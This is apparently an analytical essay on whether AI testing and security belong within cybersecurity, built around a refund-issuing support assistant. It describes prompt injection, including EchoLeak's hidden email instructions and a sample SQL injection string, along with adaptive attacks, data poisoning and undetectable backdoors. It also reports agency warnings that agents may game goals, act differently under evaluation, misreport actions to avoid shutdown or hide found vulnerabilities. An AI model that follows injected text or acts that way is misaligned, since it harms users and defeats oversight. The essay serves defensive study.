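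NGINX's own notice is milder. Dounin (2021), in *nginx security advisory (CVE-2021-23017)*, says that a specially crafted response could overwrite one byte of memory, crash a process and potentially let the attacker run code. The flaw affected only servers with a particular setting, and the attacker had to be able to forge replies from the server that looks up internet addresses. Overwriting one byte could still do serious damage, so the example is still valid. But the NGINX developers could find the faulty code and release a corrected version, and critics of this view doubt that developers can do the same for a model. The cryptographic example is weaker. A good encryption program picks an unpredictable key and then uses it exactly as its specification requires, whereas the assistant's makers worry that they can't predict whether it will refund the right customer.

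### What Rice's theorem rules out

Spring and Bawa also argue from Rice's theorem that nobody can prove non-trivial properties of "any computer program in general ahead of time". The theorem does not mean that no program's behaviour can be proved. If it did, conventional software and models would be equally uncertain, and there would be little reason to treat them differently.

It concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. "Never refunds more than £50" is one. For any such property, Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that takes every possible program and always answers correctly whether the program has it:

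there is no algorithm C such that, for every program p, C(p) = "yes" if p has the property and "no" if it does not

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a perfect checker for the £50 property exists. For any program a and input i, we can write a new program t that first runs a on i, without access to payments, and then refunds £60. Since t reaches the refund only if a stops, t breaks the limit exactly when a stops on i. Checking t would therefore tell us whether a stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs and inputs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

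The words "for every program" are essential, because engineers who want to prove something about one program do not need a method that works on all of them. If the payment code compares each amount with £50 before paying and refuses anything larger, and no other code can make a payment, the proof that no payment exceeds £50 is short. Much larger proofs exist too. An operating system's kernel is the central program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) published a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small kernel, always follows its specification. They believed it was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

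AI has since made this kind of work much faster. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel not designed for verification. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof about 1.6 million. They finished in 102 days, including building their framework, and found 11 bugs in xv6. A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote it.

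Their theorem covers only what the system must never do, so it does not guarantee that the system will make progress. It also does not rule out one process leaking data to another, and it assumes that their model of the hardware is right. But it does exclude concurrency bugs, off-by-one errors and buffer overflows from the kernel. The race conditions in the Therac-25 were concurrency bugs, and the NGINX flaw was an overwrite of a single byte. Spring and Bawa's examples of the unpredictability of software are therefore close to the errors that Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved absent from a real program.

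Many models are hard to check mainly because of the amount of computation required, not because of Rice's theorem. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a neural network of fixed size performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs, so the question is decidable. But an email of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Cleverer methods avoid trying every input, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that the general problem is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which data passes through the layers once. No known method is fast in every case, although particular networks and properties may still be manageable. An agent that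 runs its model in a loop might never stop, so Rice's theorem applies again, but Melo and colleagues note that limiting the number of steps guarantees that it stops.

So the theorem rules out a universal checker for both software and models, but it does not show that they are equally hard to verify. Engineers may still be able to prove properties of a particular program, and this is much easier for conventional software. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could state what a kernel should do and reason through its code one piece at a time, but the assistant's makers have no comparable specification. However, Spring and Bawa's argument does not depend on the theorem. Proof is an established way to verify software, and AI TEVV could belong within software TEVV even if some software TEVV methods worked badly on models.

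### One discipline or two

Sinha and colleagues set out the opposing view, that AI and software are fundamentally different. Its supporters want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities and separate bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), and they worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that security teams have absorbed large changes before, including the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. Those teams also have what AI red teams mostly lack: written rules of engagement, realistic threat models, maintained tools and a habit of reporting flaws to everyone affected. Researchers once found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability, and better coordination might have prevented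 that release.

Proponents of this view concede that many well-known flaws in models have no fix. Cybersecurity has some too, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the weaknesses of the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks. Security teams cope with these by blocking particular exploits, making attacks harder and adding other layers of defence. But flaws that cannot be patched are exceptions in conventional security, where a small code change is often enough, and may be usual in AI.

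In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), six agencies from the Five Eyes countries tell organisations to handle AI security within existing frameworks, "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". The six are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA, the US National Security Agency and their British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. AI systems run on ordinary hardware, communicate over ordinary networks and face many of the same threats as other computers. The agencies argue that as organisations build AI into more of their work, the distinction between AI risks and other risks disappears.

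One of their scenarios resembles the support assistant. An organisation uses an agent to sort customers' support tickets and connects it to another company's scheduling tool without properly reviewing the tool's privileges. An attacker compromises the tool. The agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Security engineers would recognise all of these mistakes, including the excessive access and the weak separation between agents, from systems without AI.

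Much of the same document's section on "behaviour risks" concerns agents that nobody has attacked. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. This is an example of specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as stated but defeats the goal's purpose. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations, misreport their actions to avoid being shut down, or hide vulnerabilities they have found. They conclude that agents bring security risks beyond those of traditional software, and that organisations should use them only for low-risk tasks.

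This changes what a single discipline has to include, but it does not contradict their case for one. Security teams have some experience with trusted insiders who misbehave, and Sinha and colleagues see a parallel with misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions. For problems that arise between components, ASD's ACSC and its partners bring safety engineering into cybersecurity by recommending System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Leveson, the co-author of the Therac-25 investigation. Analysts using it start from the losses they want to avoid and work out how each control action could lead to one. For the assistant, they would ask when issuing a refund could do harm and when failing to issue one could.

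### Which claim each text makes

Software assurance is broader than cybersecurity. It covers whether a car's brakes work in the rain as well as whether a stranger can take control of them. AI testing could therefore be entirely a part of software testing and still fall mostly outside cybersecurity.

| Text | What it places inside what | Does that include refunding the wrong order by mistake? |
|---|---|---|
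| Lai and Spring | The security of AI products inside secure-by-design software practice | No |
| Spring and Bawa | AI TEVV inside software TEVV | Yes, as a question of reliability |
| Sinha and colleagues | AI red teaming inside cyber red teaming | Only if an attacker could cause it |
| ASD's ACSC | AI security inside cybersecurity | Partly, as a behaviour risk |

Spring and Bawa make the broadest of these claims, but it is about software. They add in a footnote that some organisations treat software TEVV as part of managing product quality, which is not a security function. The other texts are about cybersecurity, but they place only security work or red teaming inside it. None of the four says that all AI assurance belongs to cybersecurity. The company selling the assistant could agree with all of them and still have its security team handle hostile emails and stolen passwords while its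 quality team counts the refunds that go to the wrong order.

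## The view that flaws in models cannot be repaired like flaws in software

When someone reports a vulnerability in ordinary software, the developers find the faulty code, correct it, test the fix and send it to customers. Some specialists doubt that this routine works for models. They argue that a language model has no boundary between instructions and data that developers could repair, and that retraining a model to remove one fault can change its behavior elsewhere. If they are right, the company selling the support assistant can make hostile emails less likely to succeed but can never fully fix the problem.

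### How a parameterised query ends SQL injection

NCSC made the argument about boundaries to security professionals in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, then its technical director for platforms research. He warned that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests a remedy that does not exist for language models.

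Suppose the shop's website lets customers look up their orders by email address. A careless programmer builds the database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '[what the visitor typed]'`

A visitor who types ann@example.com gets Ann's orders. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the command into this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`

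The visitor's first quotation mark ends the address, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. Because one always equals one, the condition holds for every row and the database returns every customer's orders.

With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command and the address separately:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The database fixes the structure of the command first and uses the visitor's text only as a value to compare with the stored addresses. The hostile text matches none of them. This defense works even if the programmer did not foresee the attack, however skilled the attacker is.

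### Why a language model has no such boundary

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens and computes how likely each possible next token is:

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

In the support assistant, tokens 1 to 400 might be the company's instructions and tokens 401 to 600 a customer's email. Developers can put markers between the two, but the markers are also tokens, and the model processes them all in the same calculation. Training can make the model rarely treat text after a certain marker as an instruction, but this is only a learned tendency, whereas the database enforces the structure of a query every time. David C lists the usual defences as detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions, and marking which text is data. He thinks they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

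This shows that there is no guarantee against attacks, but not that they must often succeed. A clerk reads the manager's memos and the customers' letters in the same way, yet seldom confuses them. David C writes only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that he thought the usual defences were doomed, but he recommends marking external text as data because it makes attacks harder. He does distrust blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

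### The inherently confusable deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted component that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. For example, a program that prints invoices might have access to every customer's file and print any file a visitor names. A programmer can fix this by making the program check the visitor's permissions first. But a language model cannot reliably determine whose request it is carrying out, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

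Designers should therefore plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. David C likes a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer can ask for a refund but cannot issue one, so under this rule an assistant reading a customer's email could only pass on the request. The £50 limit is a compromise, because it lets the model do something the customer could not, up to a fixed cost. How well such designs contain a hijacked model depends on the rest of the system.

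Even good design leaves some risk. David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate that risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". An assistant that reads emails from strangers and can also export the customer database is probably one such system.

He also notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the flaw rare. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they ignore prompt injection, which, unlike SQL injection, has no complete remedy.

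### Why retraining is not a local repair

The other argument applies to any flaw that developers try to train out of a model. Suppose the assistant wrongly refunds a particular kind of email, and the laboratory retrains the model until it stops. Retraining adds a change Δ to the weights w. For a small change, the effect on the model's output for any email x is roughly

f(x; w + Δ) − f(x; w) ≈ ∇f(x; w) · Δ

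where ∇f(x; w) measures how sensitive the output for x is to each weight. The laboratory chose Δ to correct one kind of email, but the same Δ appears in the formula for every other email, and its effect there is zero only by luck. Adjusting a small part of the model does not avoid this if the model uses that part on every email. Developers can mix ordinary examples into the retraining to hold the rest of the behaviour steady, but only for the sorts of email they thought to include.

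New versions of models can get worse in some respects. Anthropic reported mixed results when it compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models, though safety instructions in the prompt improved its responses. A new version contains many changes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a single repair. It does show that a careful developer can release an update that is weaker in one respect, and has to measure the model's behaviour to find out.

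Software patches also break things, so developers rerun old tests after each one. But a reviewer could read the changed lines in the 2021 NGINX fix and see why the faulty write could no longer happen. The difference between two versions of a large model is a list of billions of small numbers, and nobody can read it and confirm that the assistant will now ignore instructions in emails. Confidence in the repair therefore has to come from testing.

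### Defences against attackers who adapt

It is easy to test a defence badly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had typically tested them against a fixed list of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

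The researchers tried to break each defence with methods that repeatedly propose an attack, score the result and build on what worked. They used four versions of this loop. The first follows gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. The second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and the third has a language model mutate the most successful attacks so far. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 human participants.

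| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% for both methods, from as low as 1% with fixed attacks |
| Training on known attacks | Fine-tunes the model to resist a collection of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign, which had reported 2% |
| Detectors | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | Over 90% for three detectors, 71% for the fourth |
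| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test that an injection should disturb | 76% for MELON, 95% once the attacker knew its design |

StruQ, one of the training-based defences, is the closest in purpose to a parameterised query because it teaches a model to keep instructions and data separate. The attacking model got past it in every case tested, mostly with text that imitated system instructions. This fits David C's account, in which a boundary that exists only as a learned tendency fails on inputs that training did not cover.

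Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks did not generalise. Only training that kept searching for new attacks gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. They still see some use for detectors, which stop unsophisticated attackers and are easy to add.

The percentages do not rank the defences, because the researchers kept each defence's original test where they could. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. In the detector tests, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, whereas someone emailing the support assistant would see only its reply. The researchers set out to learn whether the defences could be broken, not what resources a fraudster would need to break them.

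A smaller retest found a narrower gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across the defences, the best attack's success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks, including MELON and MetaSecAlign, did much worse against adaptive ones. The paper attributes this to defences that judge each piece of text by itself without checking whether an action serves the user's task, and to training examples that cover too few strategies.

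### Newer models and stronger attackers

Models have become much harder to hijack since then. The main public record comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in attacking AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all cases, leave no sign of it in the reply the user saw. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

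The competitors could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a fraudster would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often agents are hijacked in practice. But the competitors kept succeeding at a steady pace throughout the competition, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

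By July 2026 the best models resisted prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers targeting Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was barely better than its predecessor. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

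Results also depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with added safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern. The model rarely failed when attackers typed to it directly, but it failed more often when the attack arrived through tools and outside content, a category that includes the support assistant's emails.

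In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* whether the low scores meant that developers had solved the problem. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent working on one task receives tool output containing text meant to make it call an unrelated tool. They usually chose a harmless call, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task, because a model might refuse a harmful action only because it is harmful, even after accepting the attacker's instruction.

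Their attacker was a group of sixteen AI agents in eight teams. The agents attacked separately but shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. Each had 20 tries per scenario, for a total of up to 320. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted every attack in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and each of three leading open-weight models in only one.

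With 150 tries per scenario, groups built on any of three weaker Gemini models never got past Gemini 4 Argon, but a group built on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios. A model's score on such a test therefore depends on the attacker used. Unlike the protection provided by parameterised queries, the score can fall when a better attacking model comes out, even if the defending model has not changed.

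In their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, so a finished product should be harder to attack. In a separate test they left those defences on and used explicitly malicious goals, a different attacking model and only 25 tries. Their method then succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 99 of 100 in the main experiment. The results support David C's central point, because attacks still succeed against the best model tested. They also show that training can reduce the risk much further than the 2025 retests suggested.

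### Poisoned training data

Unlike prompt injection, which leaves the model unchanged, data poisoning puts the flaw into the weights, where it is harder to remove. Developers used to take some comfort from the size of their training sets, because earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, and even 0.1% of a large model's training data is a huge amount of text.

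Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more data. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to each training set. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

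One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Using a hundred times as much clean data made little difference to the attack's success. If the company fine-tunes the assistant on old customer emails and a fraudster has planted enough of them, the company cannot count on the legitimate emails to dilute their effect.

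In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters that switched its output from English to German, then continued training on clean data. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also tested only simple backdoors, and a more complex one, such as a hidden rule about when to approve refunds, might take more poisoned examples.

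### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can be impossible in practice to find a backdoor by examining the finished model. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

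One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The firm adds a component that checks the small details of the input for a valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Without the key, it is infeasible to forge a signature or to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This holds for a bank that can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. The company selling the assistant has the same limited access because it rents its model through an API.

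The other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient program can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering.

The proofs assume that nobody can forge the signatures used in the signature construction, and that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve for the constructions that withstand full inspection, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this kind. The more important limit is that the proofs of full undetectability cover only random Fourier features, an older and simpler method, and networks with a single hidden layer. They do not cover today's language models.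 They still rule out the general claim that a sufficiently careful reading of the weights will always reveal a backdoor, and they are an obstacle to certifying that a model is robust.

The firm in this story controls the training process. An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position, according to a proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026). If the attacker plants a trigger rule by giving the training algorithm m labelled examples, the algorithm has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same algorithm and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a cryptographic one would be, the attacker's own training also fails.

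Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's models applied a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For a rule designed to be hard, both sides did no better than guessing. The result depends on the defender having the weights and representative examples of the trigger. A company that does not know its model has a backdoor has no such examples, and learning the trigger rule does not remove the backdoor.

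### Identifiers, scores and disclosure

Lai and Spring wanted flaws in AI products to receive CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describes the programme that issues these numbers as voluntary and international. EchoLeak shows how well CVE records fit such flaws.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. The company Aim Security found that an attacker could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot might later retrieve the email while answering an unrelated question and follow the instructions, without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how several safeguards failed in turn. A detector missed the hidden instructions, and a filter missed one way of writing links. The browser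 then automatically loaded an image through a Microsoft address that the security rules allowed.

Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had updated its products and that no customers had been affected or needed to do anything. Engineers know how to repair faulty link filters and overly permissive browser rules, and blocking any step this attack depends on stops it. But *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) identifies the underlying weakness as the agent's inability to distinguish a user's request from text it has retrieved. Blocking one route by which data can leave does not fix that weakness. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, Microsoft also offers settings that stop Copilot from processing external emails, though they make it somewhat less useful. These settings would be less necessary if Copilot could read hostile emails safely.

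The flaw's record, CVE-2025-32711, does not fit this history well. GCVE (2025) lists it under "exclusively hosted service" with no affected version number, so customers cannot check for the fix by comparing versions. This is common for cloud software and is unrelated to AI. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as command injection, while the GCVE entry now uses a broader category of injection.

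The severity scores differ too. INCIBE gives 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* gives 7.5 (high). The 7.5 describes an attack that anyone can attempt over a network, without special access or help from a user, and that exposes confidential data but does not alter it. Neither score measures how often the attack works, though for a model the difference between success rates of 0.2% and 20% may matter more than anything the score includes. The closest component, attack complexity, has only two values, low and high.

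EchoLeak was a flaw in a product, but it is less clear whether a model should have CVE records of its own. NVIDIA argues that it generally should not, and sorts the proposed cases into three groups. The first is flaws in the software around a model. The second is supply-chain security problems, such as tampered weights and poisoned datasets. The third is statistical behaviours, such as memorising data or being open to adversarial examples, which NVIDIA does not count as vulnerabilities and expects application designers to deal with. The CVE Board's AI working group took a similar view, according to the Board's minutes. It found that most issues arise in applications, and drafted a guide to when flaws in AI systems should get identifiers.

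This keeps permanent weaknesses out of the catalogue, but it also leaves out information that the company selling the assistant would need. If the laboratory released a model ten times easier to hijack than the last one, the company could not learn this from a CVE record under NVIDIA's scheme.

Laboratories' published test results and shared competitions partly fill the gap. Gray Swan's competition has become a recurring event, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bug bounty for prompt injection, which several laboratories are sponsoring. Disclosure differs from that for ordinary software, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. An attack on a model may have no complete fix, and it may also work on other companies' models. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks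 on its own models and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which were on the open Qwen model and none of which worked on a closed model. Withholding details makes attacks harder to reproduce. Kurakin and colleagues could not reproduce most earlier adaptive attacks because the attacks' developers had not released the code.

### Weaknesses that security already manages

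Defenders of the cybersecurity view can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the conclusion that AI needs a separate discipline. Sinha and colleagues pointed to Spectre and internet routing as weaknesses that security teams live with. Employees are a better comparison, because no company has made its staff immune to fraudulent emails. Companies instead limit what each employee can do alone and watch for unusual payments. Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam made this comparison to Infosecurity Magazine in response to David C, likening AI agents to insider threats and calling for monitoring and containment.

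David C recommends much the same. He tells companies to log what the model does and look for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. The two sides mostly agree on what the company should do next, but they disagree about whether anyone should describe a model as patched and whether security teams used to closing vulnerabilities will recognise one that stays open.

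One weakness of the comparison with staff is that clerks differ, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. But the shops that use the assistant may all be running the same model, so an email that works at one has a good chance of working at the others. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several families of models.

This affects how the company should calculate its losses. If one hostile email in 500 succeeded and each success cost £50, then 10,000 hostile emails would cost about £1,000, which a large shop might accept as it accepts some shoplifting. But a fraudster who found an email that worked would send it again, and if it worked every time, the next 10,000 emails would cost £500,000. The company therefore needs a limit on total refunds as well as on each refund, and someone to notice when refunds rise. It can then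 manage the risk much as it manages card fraud. It could not manage the risk this way for an assistant with access to every customer's address, because one successful email would be enough to leak the whole list.

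## The view that AI assurance is wider than cybersecurity

Even if the company selling the support assistant could stop every hostile email, the assistant could still refund the wrong order, turn down honest customers because of how they write, or tell someone whose new heater smells of burning to keep using it until a replacement arrives. These failures can happen without an attacker, and a security team could test the assistant thoroughly without finding them. Engineers who work on aircraft, reactors and medical machines have always had to plan for such failures. Some specialists therefore want AI assurance to start from safety engineering, with security as one part of it.

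### Failures with no attacker

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, sorts AI incidents by whether anyone intended them. It classes backdoors and data poisoning as intentional, and data drift, user error, discrimination and unauthorised decisions by the system as unintentional.

Discrimination is easy to overlook because averages hide it. Suppose nine in ten valid claims come from customers who write fluent English, and the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of those. If it wrongly refuses 11% of the rest, its overall rate of wrong refusals is

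0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

The shop might well accept 2%. The company can discover the 11% only by measuring the two groups separately, which someone testing for attacks has no reason to do. A safety engineer might miss it too, because a refused £20 claim barely counts as a danger under NIST's definition of safety. People who take the wide view of assurance therefore usually include fairness as well as safety.

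Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, argued for a safety engineer's approach in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She objected to AI developers using "safety" to mean that a model does what its designers intend. Safety engineers ask whether a system harms people or their surroundings, and a system can cause such harm while working as intended. For example, if the shop told the assistant to keep refunds low, the assistant might comply by refusing valid claims.

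Engineers also need to know what a system is for before they can list its hazards, which is hard with a language model because people can use it for almost anything. Khlaaf borrows a solution from self-driving cars, whose makers specify an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car should be able to drive, such as motorways in dry weather. The company could limit the assistant's domain to emails in English about orders from the past year, at shops that do not sell medicines. Any other email would go to a clerk. The company could then list the hazards within that domain, rank them by severity and likelihood, and collect a realistic sample of emails for testing.

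An operational design domain specifies the conditions a safety claim covers, much as a threat model does for a security claim. It is harder to enforce for text than for roads. A car can detect rain with a sensor, but an email assistant has to judge from the email itself whether it is a kind it can handle, and it may misjudge. Attackers will also deliberately send emails that fall outside the domain.

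### One step of a hazard analysis

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that the Five Eyes agencies recommend for agents, to find hazards before anything goes wrong. Analysts first name the losses, such as money paid to the wrong person, and the hazardous states that lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. In the assistant's case, the shop's manager controls the model through its settings, and the model controls the payment code through the command "issue refund". The model gets its feedback from the order database.

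Next they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe, using four standard prompts. For "issue refund", the result might look like this:

| How the command could be unsafe | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it when it should not | The assistant refunds an order that arrived on time, or pays the wrong customer |
| The controller does not give it when it should | The assistant refuses a valid claim |
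| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant pays before the warehouse has cancelled the parcel, so the customer gets the money and the goods |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant keeps sending part-refunds after the shop has settled the claim |

The last prompt suits continuous commands, such as braking, better than single payments. A team might not think of the early payment without the table, because every component works correctly and the loss comes from their timing.

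Analysts turn each entry into a constraint. The payment code could block any refund until the warehouse confirms the cancellation, and could check that the order was late and belongs to the customer who wrote. The analysts look for causes only after this. The assistant might pay the wrong customer because it confused two order numbers, because the database was out of date, because the laboratory had replaced the model, or because an email contained a hidden instruction. Only the hidden instruction is an attack, but the same check on the order guards against all of these causes to some degree. This is a good argument for starting from the harm, since a team that started from attackers might have built a detector for hostile emails, which would not catch a confused order number.

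Refusals of valid claims are harder to prevent with a check in the payment code, because no simple check can decide whether a rambling complaint deserves a refund. STPA identifies this danger but does not estimate how often the model will refuse wrongly, so the company still has to test for that.

### Outside assurers

The UK government also defines assurance broadly. In *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024), its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The department connects assurance to five principles for regulators. One covers safety, security and robustness, and the others cover transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. The assurance techniques it describes include impact assessments, formal verification and bias audits,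 which would compare the assistant's refusals across groups of customers.

The department would like independent companies to do much of this work, in the way that auditors check a firm's accounts. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) describes a market that is not ready, because buyers struggle to judge the quality of an assurer's work, too few people have the right mix of skills, and assurers often cannot get enough information about the systems they assess. The department planned to bring professional bodies together to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards certifying individual assurers. It also announced an £11 million fund for new methods.

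Certifying assurers should keep out the incompetent, but it does not establish how to assess a system. Accountants have agreed rules for what counts as revenue, whereas assurers have no equally settled rules for how many emails to test or what gap between groups of customers is too large. The shortage of information is also a serious problem in assuring the support assistant, because the laboratory holds the model and training records, and the software company has no power to disclose them.

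### How US agencies sort AI incidents

In 2026 NIST began to build a similar distinction into its incident-response guidance. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop that May, NIST staff members Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, the AI system is the "object" of the event because someone compromises it, for example through prompt injection, data poisoning or model theft. In an AI-induced incident, the system is the "subject", and its misuse or malfunction causes harm. Their examples of malfunction include hallucinations (confident false statements) and sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's delusions. They planned separate workstreams for the two categories.

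NIST's existing incident guidance, SP 800-61, covers only part of this. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) told the workshop that the guidance is for cybersecurity incidents, in which AI can be a victim, a deceiver or a tool that multiplies an attacker's efforts. According to MeriTalk, NIST is now considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has also concluded that existing frameworks do not adequately cover AI systems that behave abnormally for reasons nobody can observe. It warns that responders who cannot tell how far a problem extends may suspend far more of a system than they need to.

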